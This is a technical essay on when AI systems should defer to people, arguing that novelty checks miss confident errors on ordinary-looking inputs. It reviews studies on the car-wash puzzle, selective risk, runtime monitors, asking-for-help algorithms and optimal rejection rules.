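# Confident errors on ordinary-looking inputs and the limits of novelty checks

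## Deferral, novelty checks and self-assessment

An AI system defers when it declines to act or answer and passes the case to a person or another system. To defer at the right moments, it needs some sign that it is about to fail. Much of the research on such signs concerns novelty. Engineers test whether an input is unlike the model's training data, because they expect models to do well on familiar material and badly elsewhere. But models also fail on ordinary-looking inputs, sometimes with great confidence.

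A one-line puzzle shared on social media in February 2026 is a clear example of a confident error on an ordinary-looking question. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recount this episode in *The Model Says Walk*, along with a follow-up test by the firm Opper AI in which only five of 53 models answered correctly across repeated trials. They then compared the probabilities that seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download and inspect) gave to the words "walk" and "drive". Six of the seven favoured walking under all six phrasings of the question. Their average log-odds in favour of the wrong answer ranged from 2.2 to 13.8, or from about nine to one to about a million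 to one.

Asking again does not necessarily help. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put the bare question to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times and got no correct answer. Nor is the problem confined to one puzzle. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 questions in which a distracting detail hides an impossible premise, and the best of 12 models avoided the trap in 54.8% of them. (They kept the questions that exposed failures, so this is not an estimate of how often models slip in everyday use.)

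The car-wash question is short and uses common words, and walk-or-drive questions are presumably plentiful in any large collection of web text, so a test for unusual inputs would have found little to flag. A test for uncertainty would have done no better on the more confident models. What could have shown in advance that this answer would be wrong?

### Measuring deferral

A system can avoid all mistakes by passing every case to a person, but then it does none of the work itself. A low error rate therefore means little unless we also know how often the system deferred, so researchers report two numbers together. The first is coverage, the share of inputs on which the system acts. An assistant that answers 800 of 1,000 questions and defers the other 200 has a coverage of 80%. The second is the error rate among accepted inputs, which the technical literature calls selective risk. If 40 of those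 800 answers are wrong, the selective risk is 5%. If the same assistant would have got 100 wrong by answering all 1,000 questions, deferral prevented 60 errors but also withheld 140 correct answers.

The system usually defers when a suspicion score crosses a threshold. A stricter threshold lets fewer errors through but lowers coverage, the share of inputs the system answers. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the score separates errors from correct outputs, without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen error as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct output. If the score does so in 85 of every 100 such pairs, the AUROC is 0.85, while random scores give 0.5.

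An average like this can hide the errors that matter here. If 85 of 100 errors look more suspect than every correct output and the other 15 look less suspect than every correct output, the AUROC is again 0.85, which seems respectable. But those 15 errors are the outputs the system rates as least suspect, so it could remove them all only by deferring on everything.

The novelty literature also uses AUROC, but to measure how well a score separates novel inputs from ordinary ones. A score that does this well may not be good at detecting errors. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, trained the same image classifier in two ways on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. One version was better at telling handwritten digits from the photographs, but its confidence predicted its own mistakes on the photographs less well than the other version's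 did.

### Ordinary errors and novel successes

An input can be novel or familiar, and the output can be right or wrong in either case. Novelty checks get two of these four combinations wrong. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) call wrong outputs on familiar inputs "in-distribution errors" and correct outputs on novel inputs "model generalization".

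| | Right output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary input** | Routine success. The system should act, and a novelty check lets it. | In-distribution error. The system should defer, but a novelty check lets it act. |
| **Novel input** | Model generalization. The system could act, but a novelty check makes it defer. | Failure on a novel input. The system should defer, and a novelty check makes it do so. |

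One of their illustrations gives figures for all four cells. A standard image network correctly labelled 93.7% of the ordinary test pictures in CIFAR-10, a smaller relative of CIFAR-100 with ten classes. The remaining 6.3% belong in the top right cell, including an unaltered photograph of a frog that the network labelled a ship. At the strongest brightness distortion shown, accuracy fell to 37.9%. A perfect novelty check, which rejected every distorted picture and accepted every original, would discard the 37.9% that the network still got right and accept the mislabelled frog. The division into rows is also less clear than it looks in the table, because at a milder distortion the network was still right about four times in five, and it is hard to say whether those pictures are novel.

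The top right cell can even contain training examples, which are as ordinary as inputs get. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that a trained classifier often mislabels some of the data it learned from.

Some errors in this cell have low confidence. A classifier's softmax confidence is the highest probability it assigns to any class, and a simple threshold on it will catch these errors. The rest are confident in-distribution errors, in which the classifier gives a wrong output with high confidence on an ordinary-looking input. These pass both a novelty check and a confidence threshold.

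Three causes of such errors matter most for deferral. One is spurious features, cues that accompanied the right answer in training but did not make it right. The car-wash error resembles this. When Li, Zhang and colleagues increased the distance to the car wash, the preference for walking faded smoothly, much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. The need to bring the car changed how strong that preference was at a given distance, but it did not determine the answer, and the six failing models switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

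In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) define adversarial inputs as deliberate modifications of in-distribution data that make a model fail with high confidence. Their example is an attacker painting black lines on a road so that a car's vision system mistakes them for lane markings. Researchers often count these inputs as novel because someone has altered them, but the alteration can be too small for a person to see.

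A model can also lack the knowledge to answer a question whose wording resembles thousands of questions in its training data. The car-wash error is probably not such a case, because Wu and colleagues found that models that had failed on their questions could often produce the relevant common sense once the misleading task was removed.

### World-directed and self-directed explanations

Psychologists who study animals have long argued over what it takes to decline a task sensibly. In a 2001 experiment by Robert Hampton, a monkey saw a picture on a screen, waited, and then chose whether to take a memory test or skip it. A correct answer earned a peanut, a wrong answer earned nothing, and skipping always earned a less attractive pellet. On other trials the monkey had to take the test. *Metacognition in animals*, a 2009 review by Crystal and Foote, reports that the monkey skipped more often after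 long delays and scored better on tests it had chosen than on those it had to take. It looks very much as though the monkey could tell when it had forgotten.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks the data do not require this. He distinguishes "world-directed" explanations, which credit the animal only with representations of things in its surroundings, from "self-directed" ones, which credit it with representations of its own beliefs. For the memory test, Carruthers, in *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, proposes a world-directed rule: take the test only if X was on the screen, where X is whatever the memory image shows. If no image comes to mind, the monkey declines. The monkey can follow this rule without thinking about its own memory. *Comparative Metacognition* (Carruthers and Williams, 2019) also bases the distinction on content, so "I am uncertain whether the left-hand line is longer"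 is a thought about the thinker, while "The left-hand line is longer" is a thought about a line. Whether Carruthers is right about monkeys is disputed, but the distinction is useful for machines either way.

A camera system might defer because a picture is darker than anything in the training set. This check is world-directed. It concerns the picture and the data, so the reason for deferring would hold for any model trained on that data. A system might instead defer because its network is probably wrong about the picture. This is a model-specific assessment, an estimate of whether one particular model is right on an input, and it may no longer hold for the same picture if the network is replaced with another trained on the same data.

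Carruthers and Williams observe that one process can monitor another's output without representing that process. In their example of attention, part of the mind scans perceptions that a person is not attending to and picks out anything relevant, but it tracks the things perceived, not the perceiving. By this standard, a rule that defers whenever softmax confidence falls below 0.9 depends on the model but may not be about the model. Showing that a check depends on the model therefore does not establish that it is higher-order monitoring, in which a system represents or tracks its own states rather than states of the world. A check on a model is world-directed in the strict sense if the input and the training data completely determine its score. This definition is narrower than Carruthers's usage, but an engineer can test for it by swapping the model and seeing whether the score changes.

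### What a check reads and what it predicts

Three things often go by the name of novelty check, or near it, and the swap test helps to pull them apart.

A check can use the input and the training data alone. One common design trains a separate network, an autoencoder, to compress and rebuild the training images. If it rebuilds a new image badly, that image is probably unlike the training set, and the system defers. Simpler versions check for sensor noise, odd lighting or water droplets on the lens. The model that does the actual task plays no part in the score. Ferreira and colleagues consider this independence convenient for engineers but also a handicap, because it is hard to anticipate a model's failures without looking at the model. They think such checks do well where the operating conditions are clearly defined and the model is reliably free of errors within them. The second condition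 assumes that the cases in the top right cell of the table don't occur.

Other checks use the model's features or outputs. A classifier typically turns an image into a list of numbers, its features *z*, and multiplies them by a matrix of weights *W* to get one raw score per class, the logits ℓ = *Wz*. Softmax confidence is the largest value of exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ). Logits of 5, 1 and 0 give a confidence of about 0.98, whether or not the first class is correct. The "energy" score uses log Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ). Feature-based checks use *z* directly. The Mahalanobis method, for example, fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each training class and measures how far a new input's features lie from the nearest class centre. All these scores can change with the model, even if the training data stay the same.

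Most well-known novelty detectors are of this sort. Guérin and colleagues tested six monitors, two of which use the classifier's features and four its logits. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), methods like these establish whether an input produces atypical features or an unconfident prediction, not whether it comes from the training distribution. *CORE* (2026), which proposes its own detector, notes that logit-based methods miss a novel input if it produces confident logits. For the same reason, they must also miss confident errors on ordinary inputs.

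Finally, a check can be trained to predict the model's errors directly, using a record of where the model was right and wrong. Ferreira and colleagues describe robots whose monitors learn from past performance and hand control to a human operator when they predict that the vision system will do badly. Some of these monitors take only the camera image as input, as an autoencoder does, but they are still model-specific because they have learned where one particular model fails.

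The line between novelty checks and self-assessment blurs in practice, since an engineer can use the same softmax score to flag novel inputs or likely errors. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), who apply monitoring to a system that finds the runway during landing, say in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that the methods overlap and differ mainly in their objective and in how one evaluates the result. They complain that "out-of-distribution", the usual technical label for novelty, has come to cover likely errors too. This loose usage matters for the argument over deferral, because if a detector that reads the model's logits catches an error, that is some evidence for consulting the model, even if the detector is called a novelty detector.

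### Four positions

Defenders of novelty checks hold that the approach is sound, and that better detectors and broader training data would reduce the remaining errors to a tolerable level. Advocates of self-assessment hold that an error is a property of a particular model, not of the input, so the warning should come from that model's own outputs or internal states. Those who favour an outside assessor, a separate system that predicts a model's errors without reading its internal states, reply that whatever causes a model to misjudge the world is likely to make it misjudge its own reliability too. The remaining position is to use safeguards that rely on neither novelty nor any estimate of whether the model is right. Ferreira and colleagues describe one for a mobile robot, which compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle its laser detects.

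## The case for relying on novelty checks

Defenders of novelty checks can admit that models make mistakes on ordinary inputs, but argue that testing already deals with those mistakes. Suppose engineers draw 10,000 ordinary cases at random, run the model on all of them and find no errors. If the true error rate were 0.03% or more, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time, because 0.9997 multiplied by itself 10,000 times is just under 0.05. The engineers can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is lower. This reasoning works for any model, even if nobody knows how the model arrives at its answers.

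A model's test result applies only to inputs like those in the test. In fog, or with a new type of camera, the model might fail one time in three, and the test would not have shown it. A novelty check is supposed to keep the model in conditions where the test result still holds. On this view, the check doesn't need to find errors, and it can work without using the model at all.

### The distance bound

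The argument has a simple mathematical form. Let f(x) be the model's output for an input x and g(x) the correct output, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Assume that neither changes by more than L per unit of distance between inputs (mathematicians call such functions Lipschitz), and that the two differ by at most d at every training point. If a new input x lies within distance e of a training point x₀, then

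|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(x₀)| + |f(x₀) − g(x₀)| + |g(x₀) − g(x)| ≤ Le + d + Le = d + 2Le.

The model's output and the correct output differ by at most d at x₀, and each changes by at most Le between x₀ and x. If they change in opposite directions, the error at x can reach at most d + 2Le. With L = 2, e = 0.05 and d = 0.01, that limit is 0.01 + 2 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.21. If the correct output is 1, the model's output is at least 0.79, so a system that acts above 0.5 will act correctly. Engineers can also use the formula to decide how far from the training data the system should defer. To keep the error below 0.5, it should defer whenever the nearest training point is more than about 0.12 away, since (0.5 − 0.01) / 4 ≈ 0.12.

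The distance is a world-directed score because swapping the model doesn't change it, as long as it isn't measured in the model's own features. The threshold depends on the model through L and d, but engineers can set it once, before deployment.

Since the bound is a theorem, a large error close to a training point means that one of the assumptions is false. With spurious features, the correct answer changes faster than the bound assumes. Replacing "coffee shop" with "car wash" in a question about a 50-metre trip changes the correct answer from walking to driving, while the model's answer barely changes. If that replacement counts as a distance of 0.05, the correct answer changes by 20 per unit of distance instead of 2. The bound becomes 0.01 + (2 + 20) × 0.05 = 1.11, which rules out nothing on a scale from 0 to 1.

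With adversarial inputs, the model's output changes too fast. An alteration too small to see flips the output without changing the correct label, so the bound is just as useless. When the model cannot answer a familiar-looking question, the reason may be that the fact was in the training data but the model failed to learn it, in which case d is large. If the fact was never in the training data, the correct answer again changes too fast, because two questions about the birthdays of obscure people can differ by one name and have unrelated answers.

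A distance measure that puts coffee shops and car washes far apart could rescue the bound. But whoever chooses it must already know which differences matter, which is what a model that relies on a spurious feature has failed to learn. Engineers might know this for a narrow task, but it's hard to see how they could for a general chat assistant.

### Learners that can answer "I don't know"

The bound assumes the training data has already been collected. Theorists have also studied systems that gather their data by deferring, and how much they need to defer.

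*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes a learner that receives inputs one at a time, possibly chosen by an adversary. For each input, it must either predict the output or say "I don't know" and then observe the output. A run fails if any prediction is off by more than ε, and the probability of failure must not exceed δ. The number of "I don't know" answers must also stay under a fixed bound, so the learner can't avoid errors by never predicting.

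Their first example is an agent that repeatedly travels across a network of roads. Each road has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The agent begins with the shortest route, which costs 13, and finds that a road with features [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and one with [1, 0, 0] costs 1. The weights [1, 1, 1] fit these data but put another route at 14, when it actually costs 12. An agent that trusted this estimate would never try that route. A more careful learner works out which costs follow from the data whatever the weights are. A road with features [0, 1, 1] must cost 3 − 1 = 2, but the cost of a road with [0, 0, 1] does not follow from the data. That road lies on the untried route, so the agent has a reason to try it.

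The learner's "I don't know" depends only on the data and on the hypotheses it started with, although the paper's subtitle calls this "self-aware learning". In the simplest method that Li and colleagues give, the learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the data so far, answers if they all agree, and declines if they don't. Each refusal eliminates at least one hypothesis. Suppose a bar owner knows that one regular starts fights and another prevents them, but not who they are. With 20 regulars there are 380 possible pairs, so the owner has to say "I don't know" at most 379 times, although more than a million different groups could turn up.

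All this assumes that the truth is among the hypotheses. If it isn't, the surviving hypotheses can agree on a wrong answer even for an in-distribution input, and the learner will give that answer as confidently as a right one.

A learner that must never be wrong may also have to decline a very large number of questions. Suppose the rule to be learned has the form "all of these conditions must hold", over *n* yes-or-no features. A learner that may guess can learn the rule with at most *n* + 1 mistakes, but one that may not guess can need on the order of 2^(*n*/2) refusals. For 40 features, that is at most 41 mistakes, compared with roughly a million refusals. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) studies the cases in between, where a learner can make some mistakes and also decline some questions.

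### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

Another way to relax the rules is to allow mistakes but limit their harm. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider an agent that faces T inputs in turn. At each step it either acts on its own or asks a mentor, such as a doctor supervising a medical AI, and does what the mentor would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding irreparable harm, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of getting through all T steps without such harm. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

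The main assumption, which they call local generalization, resembles the distance bound. Write m(x) for the mentor's action on input x, and μ(x, a) for the chance that action a avoids catastrophe there. Then for any two inputs x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

An action the mentor took in a similar situation is nearly as safe in the current one as the action the mentor would take now. This holds even if the agent's own policy is not smooth.

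The algorithm has two parts. The first, a standard method called Hedge, keeps mistakes rare. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy, consults the mentor at random times, and lowers the weight of policies that don't match the mentor's answers. It then draws a policy according to the weights and uses it to propose an action. The second part, a distance check, limits the harm from each mistake. The agent finds the most similar past input on which the mentor took the proposed action. If that input is close enough to the current one, the agent acts. Otherwise, it asks the mentor.

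Strictly speaking, this check fails the swap test, because the result depends on the proposed action. If the mentor braked in every similar scene and the agent proposes to accelerate, the agent will ask for help, however familiar the scene is. A plain novelty check would miss that error. So the most carefully worked-out theory of deferring on unfamiliar inputs uses the proposed action as well as the input and the training data, though it still doesn't estimate the agent's reliability.

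As T grows, the expected gap between the mentor's and the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe shrinks to zero, and so does the share of steps on which the agent asks. This guarantee holds if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense. Smoothness alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that without a limit on the class, an agent that asks only rarely is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. They divide the range of inputs into many small sections and set the right action in each one independently. The agent has to guess in most sections, and although each wrong guess carries only a small risk, the risks accumulate over many steps.

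Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to settings where actions permanently change what happens next and the agent must earn reward as well as avoid harm. They also address the worry that local generalization fails when similar inputs call for different treatment. For example, if the risk of cancer jumped abruptly for any spot on an X-ray larger than 3 mm, a 3.1 mm spot would need different treatment from a 3 mm one. They answer that a good encoding would place the two far apart, and that the agent doesn't need to know the encoding as long as it can measure distances in it. They concede that this is like requiring a perfect novelty detector, which nobody has.

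They also concede that the guarantee weakens as inputs become more complex. With *n* dimensions, the number of questions grows roughly as T^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2)). Leaving constants aside, a million steps in ten dimensions would require about 530,000 questions, which would save the mentor little work.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent with no mentor. The agent can abstain, for a reward of zero, or follow an existing policy, for a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. Liaw and Plaut show that an agent that always acts on its first input, however strange, can have an infinite expected loss. They also show that if every input is far from familiar ones, no agent can safely find out whether acting would help. They assume, though, that the existing policy does well on familiar inputs. That may be reasonable for their purposes, but their results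 can't be used to defend the assumption.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) makes an agent cautious by shaping its expectations about reward. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent initially believes that a reward as low as −L is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from a new scheme and a lot to lose. With L = 100, a scheme that seems to offer 1 with 99% probability and −100 with 1% probability has an expected value of −0.01, so an agent that is already doing well will reject it. If even the best available plan has a predicted value of −1 or less, a mentor takes over.

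They prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor nearly all the time, and that, when following its own plans, it will not be the first to trigger any event with a sufficiently simple description. The agent is an idealisation that no computer could run exactly. The safety result also covers only unprecedented events, so it gives no protection against a kind of mistake that a mentor has already made.

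### Approved operating conditions

Engineers rarely have a distance measure with the right properties, but they can write down the conditions under which a system is supposed to work, test it under those conditions, and watch for departures from them. Aviation and car engineers call these conditions the operational design domain.

The runway-finding system of Dario and colleagues is a good example. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles out, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and at most 4 degrees to either side, with further limits on roll, pitch and yaw. The runway must have its usual markings and be fully visible, in clear daylight. A monitor compares position and attitude readings with the limits. Because it applies explicit rules, engineers can verify and certify it, which they can't easily do with a neural network. Writing the conditions down also revealed that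 only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images (64%) met the position and attitude limits, and the researchers discarded the rest.

They added a simple novelty monitor, which rejects an image if its brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges is extreme compared with the training images. For comparison, they tested a third monitor, which uses the runway detector's own logits and so is not world-directed. Their results on 2,212 unaltered test images work out as follows.

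| Monitor | Coverage | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 79.5% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 80.9% | 19.9% |
| Operating conditions and image properties | 65.1% | 19.5% |
| Detector's logits | 89.4% | 18.1% |

The two world-directed monitors together rejected more than a third of the images, but the error rate among the rest barely changed. The detector had been wrong on about 21% of the rejected images, compared with 20% of all images, so rejecting images at random would have worked nearly as well.

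The image-property monitor did much better on deliberately damaged images. Under the heaviest noise, the detector failed on 82% of images, and the monitor rejected every one of them. The monitor was less reliable for some other kinds of damage. Under medium blur of one type, the detector failed on 39% of images, and the monitor caught fewer than one in six of those failures.

A defender can fairly object that a detector that fails one time in five is not a well-tested model. The researchers used a small network and a strict standard for what counted as finding the runway, and no regulator would approve the resulting detector. The experiment doesn't refute the argument, but it does show how much the argument depends on testing. However, Ferreira and colleagues consider it impossible to validate a vision system over its whole operational design domain, because images can vary in too many ways.

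### What novelty detectors measure

A monitor that checks only four image properties is crude. Most of the more sophisticated detectors use the features or outputs of the task model, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that this approach is wrong in principle. A classifier learns to tell its own classes apart, and its training doesn't require it to keep the information that would reveal a new class.

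In one demonstration, researchers trained a network that recognised aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, and the features it computed for the two overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis method, which relies on these features, separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

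A better formula might get more out of the same features. To find out how much more, the researchers built an "oracle". They took four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained a linear classifier to separate the features of familiar images from those of novel ones, using labelled examples of both. Real detectors can't be trained this way, because nobody knows in advance what the novel inputs will be. On the harder sets of novel images, even the oracle could not separate the two cleanly. The researchers call the remaining error "irreducible", and it was still over 5% with the largest network they tried. That term may be a little strong, since a non-linear classifier might do better, but ordinary detectors fell well short of even the linear oracle.

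Detectors that use a classifier's outputs have a separate problem, because the classifier can be unsure how to label an ordinary image. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, and output-based scores separated these from novel images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Adding examples of novelty to the training data helps only if they resemble the novelty that turns up later. In one experiment, a network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as novel but did poorly on hamsters and mice.

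Defenders of novelty checks can accept most of this, since it counts against detectors that use the model. A density model seems the natural alternative. Engineers train it on the ordinary data alone, and it estimates p(x), the probability of an input x among ordinary inputs. It passes the swap test by construction. The paper argues that p(x) alone cannot settle whether x is novel, because that depends on how p(x) compares with the probability of x among novel inputs. Suppose that half of the training images show dogs, spread evenly over 1,000 breeds, and half show cats, spread evenly over ten. A model that captures the frequency of each breed will assign any given dog a probability 100 times lower than any given cat, although both are ordinary.

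A common suggestion is to check whether an input is typical, rather than whether it lies where the density is high. For points drawn from a bell-shaped distribution in d dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, yet almost every point lies at a distance of about √d from it. A point at the centre is therefore very unusual in its distance but normal in the average of its coordinates, which is close to zero for nearly all the points. The data alone don't determine which of these measures to use.

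The experiments support the same conclusion. As the researchers made a density model of ImageNet features fit ordinary images less closely, it became steadily better at detecting novel ones. An image generator trained on ImageNet could often accurately reconstruct pictures of textures it had never trained on, so its reconstruction error was no guide to their novelty.

Somebody has to decide which differences between inputs count. The distance bound requires the same decision, because someone has to choose the distance measure. With operating conditions, engineers make the decision openly and can defend it to a regulator, which probably makes them the most defensible form of world-directed check. But the task must be narrow enough for someone to write the conditions down.

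### Average error rates and individual errors

Even with better detectors, the main objection would still be that an average error rate cannot show which ordinary input will fail. If a system has a tested error rate of one in 1,000 and then handles a million ordinary inputs, it will make about 1,000 errors. A perfect novelty check would accept every input that led to those errors, just as it would accept the frog mislabelled as a ship.

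The average error rate also depends on the mix of inputs. If a rare and difficult kind of ordinary input becomes ten times as common, the error rate rises, and a check that examines inputs one by one won't detect the shift. An attacker can raise the error rate further by choosing only inputs that the model gets wrong.

Defenders reply that regulators approve other equipment, such as brakes, because it fails rarely enough, without requiring anyone to predict which press of the pedal will fail. If testing reveals a pattern in the errors, such as more errors on runways seen from a steep angle, engineers can collect more training data or narrow the approved conditions. A monitor that tried to catch the remaining errors would also reject good outputs, and it would need testing itself.

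This reply is strong where single errors do little harm and nobody is choosing inputs to make the model fail. It is weaker where one error can be catastrophic, because the required failure rate may be too low to demonstrate. Showing with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a million cases takes about three million test cases without a failure, and engineers have to start again when they change the model. The reply also depends on the assumption that once engineers can find no further pattern in the inputs the model gets wrong, there is nothing left to find, but the same errors might still leave a trace in the model.

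## The case for judging inputs by what the model gets wrong

Suppose two hospitals train different networks on the same collection of X-rays, then test both on the same 1,000 new but ordinary X-rays. Each network misreads 50, but only 20 of those are the same, so there are 60 X-rays that just one network misreads. A world-directed check gives the same verdict for both networks, so on each of those 60 it either rejects a correct reading at one hospital or accepts a wrong one at the other. It therefore makes at least 60 mistakes across the two hospitals, however well it measures novelty. A check that can give different verdicts for the two networks could avoid all of these mistakes.

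This is the basic argument that deferral has to depend on the particular model. It matters less the more the models' errors overlap. If both networks misread the same 50 X-rays, one check could serve both, but it would have to detect whatever makes those X-rays difficult, which may not be novelty.

### Model scope

Guérin and colleagues put the argument in terms of a model's scope, the set of inputs on which the model is right. If f(x) is the model's output and Ω(x) the correct one, the scope is

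D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}.

A perfect monitor would accept every input in this set and reject all others. They call the attempt to approximate such a monitor "out-of-model-scope detection". A different network will probably have a different scope, and so need a different monitor. In their view, researchers adopted novelty detection as a stand-in for this task because they equated a network's knowledge with the contents of its training data.

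Scope is easier to define than novelty. Once people agree on the correct answer, an input is either inside the scope or outside it. Novelty has no such boundary, since even the test pictures researchers treat as ordinary almost never lie within the region the training pictures span, and a network has to extrapolate to handle them. Scope is also easy to measure, because engineers need only labelled examples and the model's outputs.

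Errors are hard to detect on new inputs. In a task with two possible answers, anyone with a perfect monitor could make the model perfect by reversing every answer the monitor rejected. A perfect monitor is therefore at least as hard to build as a perfect model, so practical monitors have to rely on imperfect signs of error. The definition does not specify which signs to use.

### An experiment with a perfect novelty detector

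A defender of novelty checks might hope that a perfect novelty detector would come close enough. Guérin and colleagues simulated one to find out.

They started from three collections of ordinary pictures: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They paired each collection with nine sets of unusual pictures. Three sets showed classes the network had never learned, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of ordinary test pictures, and three contained test pictures altered with standard adversarial attacks. This gave 27 test sets and, with two network architectures (a ResNet and a DenseNet), 54 scenarios.

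The researchers knew which pictures were unusual, so they could compare the network's actual errors with the decisions of a flawless detector, which would reject every unusual picture and accept all the others. In the 18 scenarios with new classes, this detector caught a median of less than 93% of the errors. In at least half of these scenarios, then, it missed more than 7% of the errors, all of them on ordinary pictures. It rejected no correct outputs here, but only because a network can't be right about a class it has no label for.

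With altered and adversarial pictures, the perfect detector caught a smaller share of the errors and rejected many correct outputs. Both happen when a network still gets many of the altered pictures right, because the detector rejects those correct outputs and the network's mistakes on ordinary pictures make up more of the total.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six monitors across the 54 scenarios: the Mahalanobis method, Outside-the-Box, softmax confidence, the energy score, and versions of the last two that use ReAct, a technique for clipping unusually large feature values. The rankings changed when they scored the monitors on detecting errors instead of novelty. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of the training images and rejects whatever falls outside, caught the largest share of errors, but it did not stand out in the same way at detecting unusual pictures.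 The benefit of ReAct was also clearest for detecting errors. An engineer who chose a monitor from the novelty rankings could easily have chosen the wrong one for catching errors.

Targeting the model's errors instead of novelty also affects how engineers should build a monitor. They usually fit it to all the training data as examples of what is safe, but one network in the study mislabelled 127 of its 50,000 training pictures. When the researchers left out the pictures a network got wrong, a simple version of Outside-the-Box caught 77% of errors on average instead of 75%, with almost no loss of precision. The gain is small but takes little extra work, and a designer thinking only about novelty would have no reason to try leaving those pictures out.

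### How the share of novel inputs changes the result

The share of errors a detector misses depends heavily on how many inputs are novel. Novelty benchmarks contain far more novel inputs than most systems would receive, so a miss rate that sounds adequate, such as 7%, may not hold in use. In *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023) note that more than half the inputs in a widely used benchmark are novel, which they call unrealistically high.

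Let π be the share of inputs that are novel, suppose that the model gets all of them wrong, and let e be its error rate on the rest. A perfect novelty check catches this share of all errors:

π / (π + (1 − π)e).

If half of the inputs are novel and e, the model's error rate on the other inputs, is 5%, the check catches 0.5 / 0.525, or 95%, of the errors. Now suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs and only 2% are novel. The model gets all 200 novel inputs wrong, along with 490 (5%) of the other 9,800. The perfect check catches 200 of these 690 errors, or 29%. If 0.1% of inputs were novel, it would catch only 2%.

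A defender can answer that 5% is a poor error rate and that proper testing would lower it. If the model erred on only 0.1% of ordinary inputs, it would make about ten errors on them, and the check would catch 95% of all errors. The arithmetic is right, but a perfect novelty check catches most errors only if novel inputs outnumber the model's mistakes on ordinary ones. That may well be true for a narrow, heavily tested system in a changeable environment. It is less likely for a general assistant whose users mostly ask familiar kinds of questions.

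An imperfect error detector also rejects some correct outputs. Suppose that, on the same 10,000 inputs, one catches 60% of the errors but rejects 10% of the correct outputs. (A score with an AUROC of about 0.86 could do this if its values were normally distributed with equal variance for right and wrong outputs.) It catches 414 errors, compared with 200 for the perfect novelty check, and lowers the error rate among accepted inputs from 5% to 3.2%. But it also withholds 931 correct answers, and coverage drops from 98% to about 87%. Whether that is a good trade depends on the consequences of errors and deferrals.

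### The optimal rejection rule

Franc and colleagues worked out the best rule for a system that receives both ordinary and novel inputs, assuming the probabilities involved are known. The reasoning below uses slightly simpler penalties than theirs.

Let p_I(x) be the probability of an input x among ordinary inputs and p_O(x) its probability among novel ones, with π again the share of novel inputs. Let r(x), the model's risk at x, be the probability that its answer is wrong if x is an ordinary input. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer to an ordinary input or any answer to a novel one, c for deferring on an ordinary input, and 0 for deferring on a novel one.

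The expected cost of answering is proportional to (1 − π)p_I(x)r(x) + πp_O(x), and that of deferring to (1 − π)p_I(x)c. Dividing both by (1 − π)p_I(x) shows that the system should defer when

r(x) + [π / (1 − π)] × [p_O(x) / p_I(x)] > c.

The second term is a novelty score, the ratio of the two probabilities, multiplied by a weight that grows with the share of novel inputs. Franc and colleagues prove that a sum of risk and weighted novelty is also optimal if engineers, instead of assigning penalties, limit how many ordinary inputs the system may reject and how many novel ones it may accept.

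With π = 0.02 and c = 0.2, the weight is about 0.02. The system should defer on an input with a 30% risk of error even if its novelty ratio is close to zero. It should defer on an input with almost no risk only if that input is about ten times as probable among novel inputs as among ordinary ones. An input with a 15% risk and a novelty ratio of 5 scores about 0.25, so the system should defer, although neither number would be enough by itself.

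The rule needs both the novelty ratio and the risk. The novelty ratio gives no information about how well the model handles a particular ordinary input. The risk, as defined here, covers only errors on ordinary inputs, and it can be low for a picture of an unknown animal that resembles a known one. If no novel inputs ever arrive, π is zero and only the risk remains. The theorem does not support abandoning novelty checks, but it rules out relying on them alone whenever the model makes avoidable errors on ordinary inputs.

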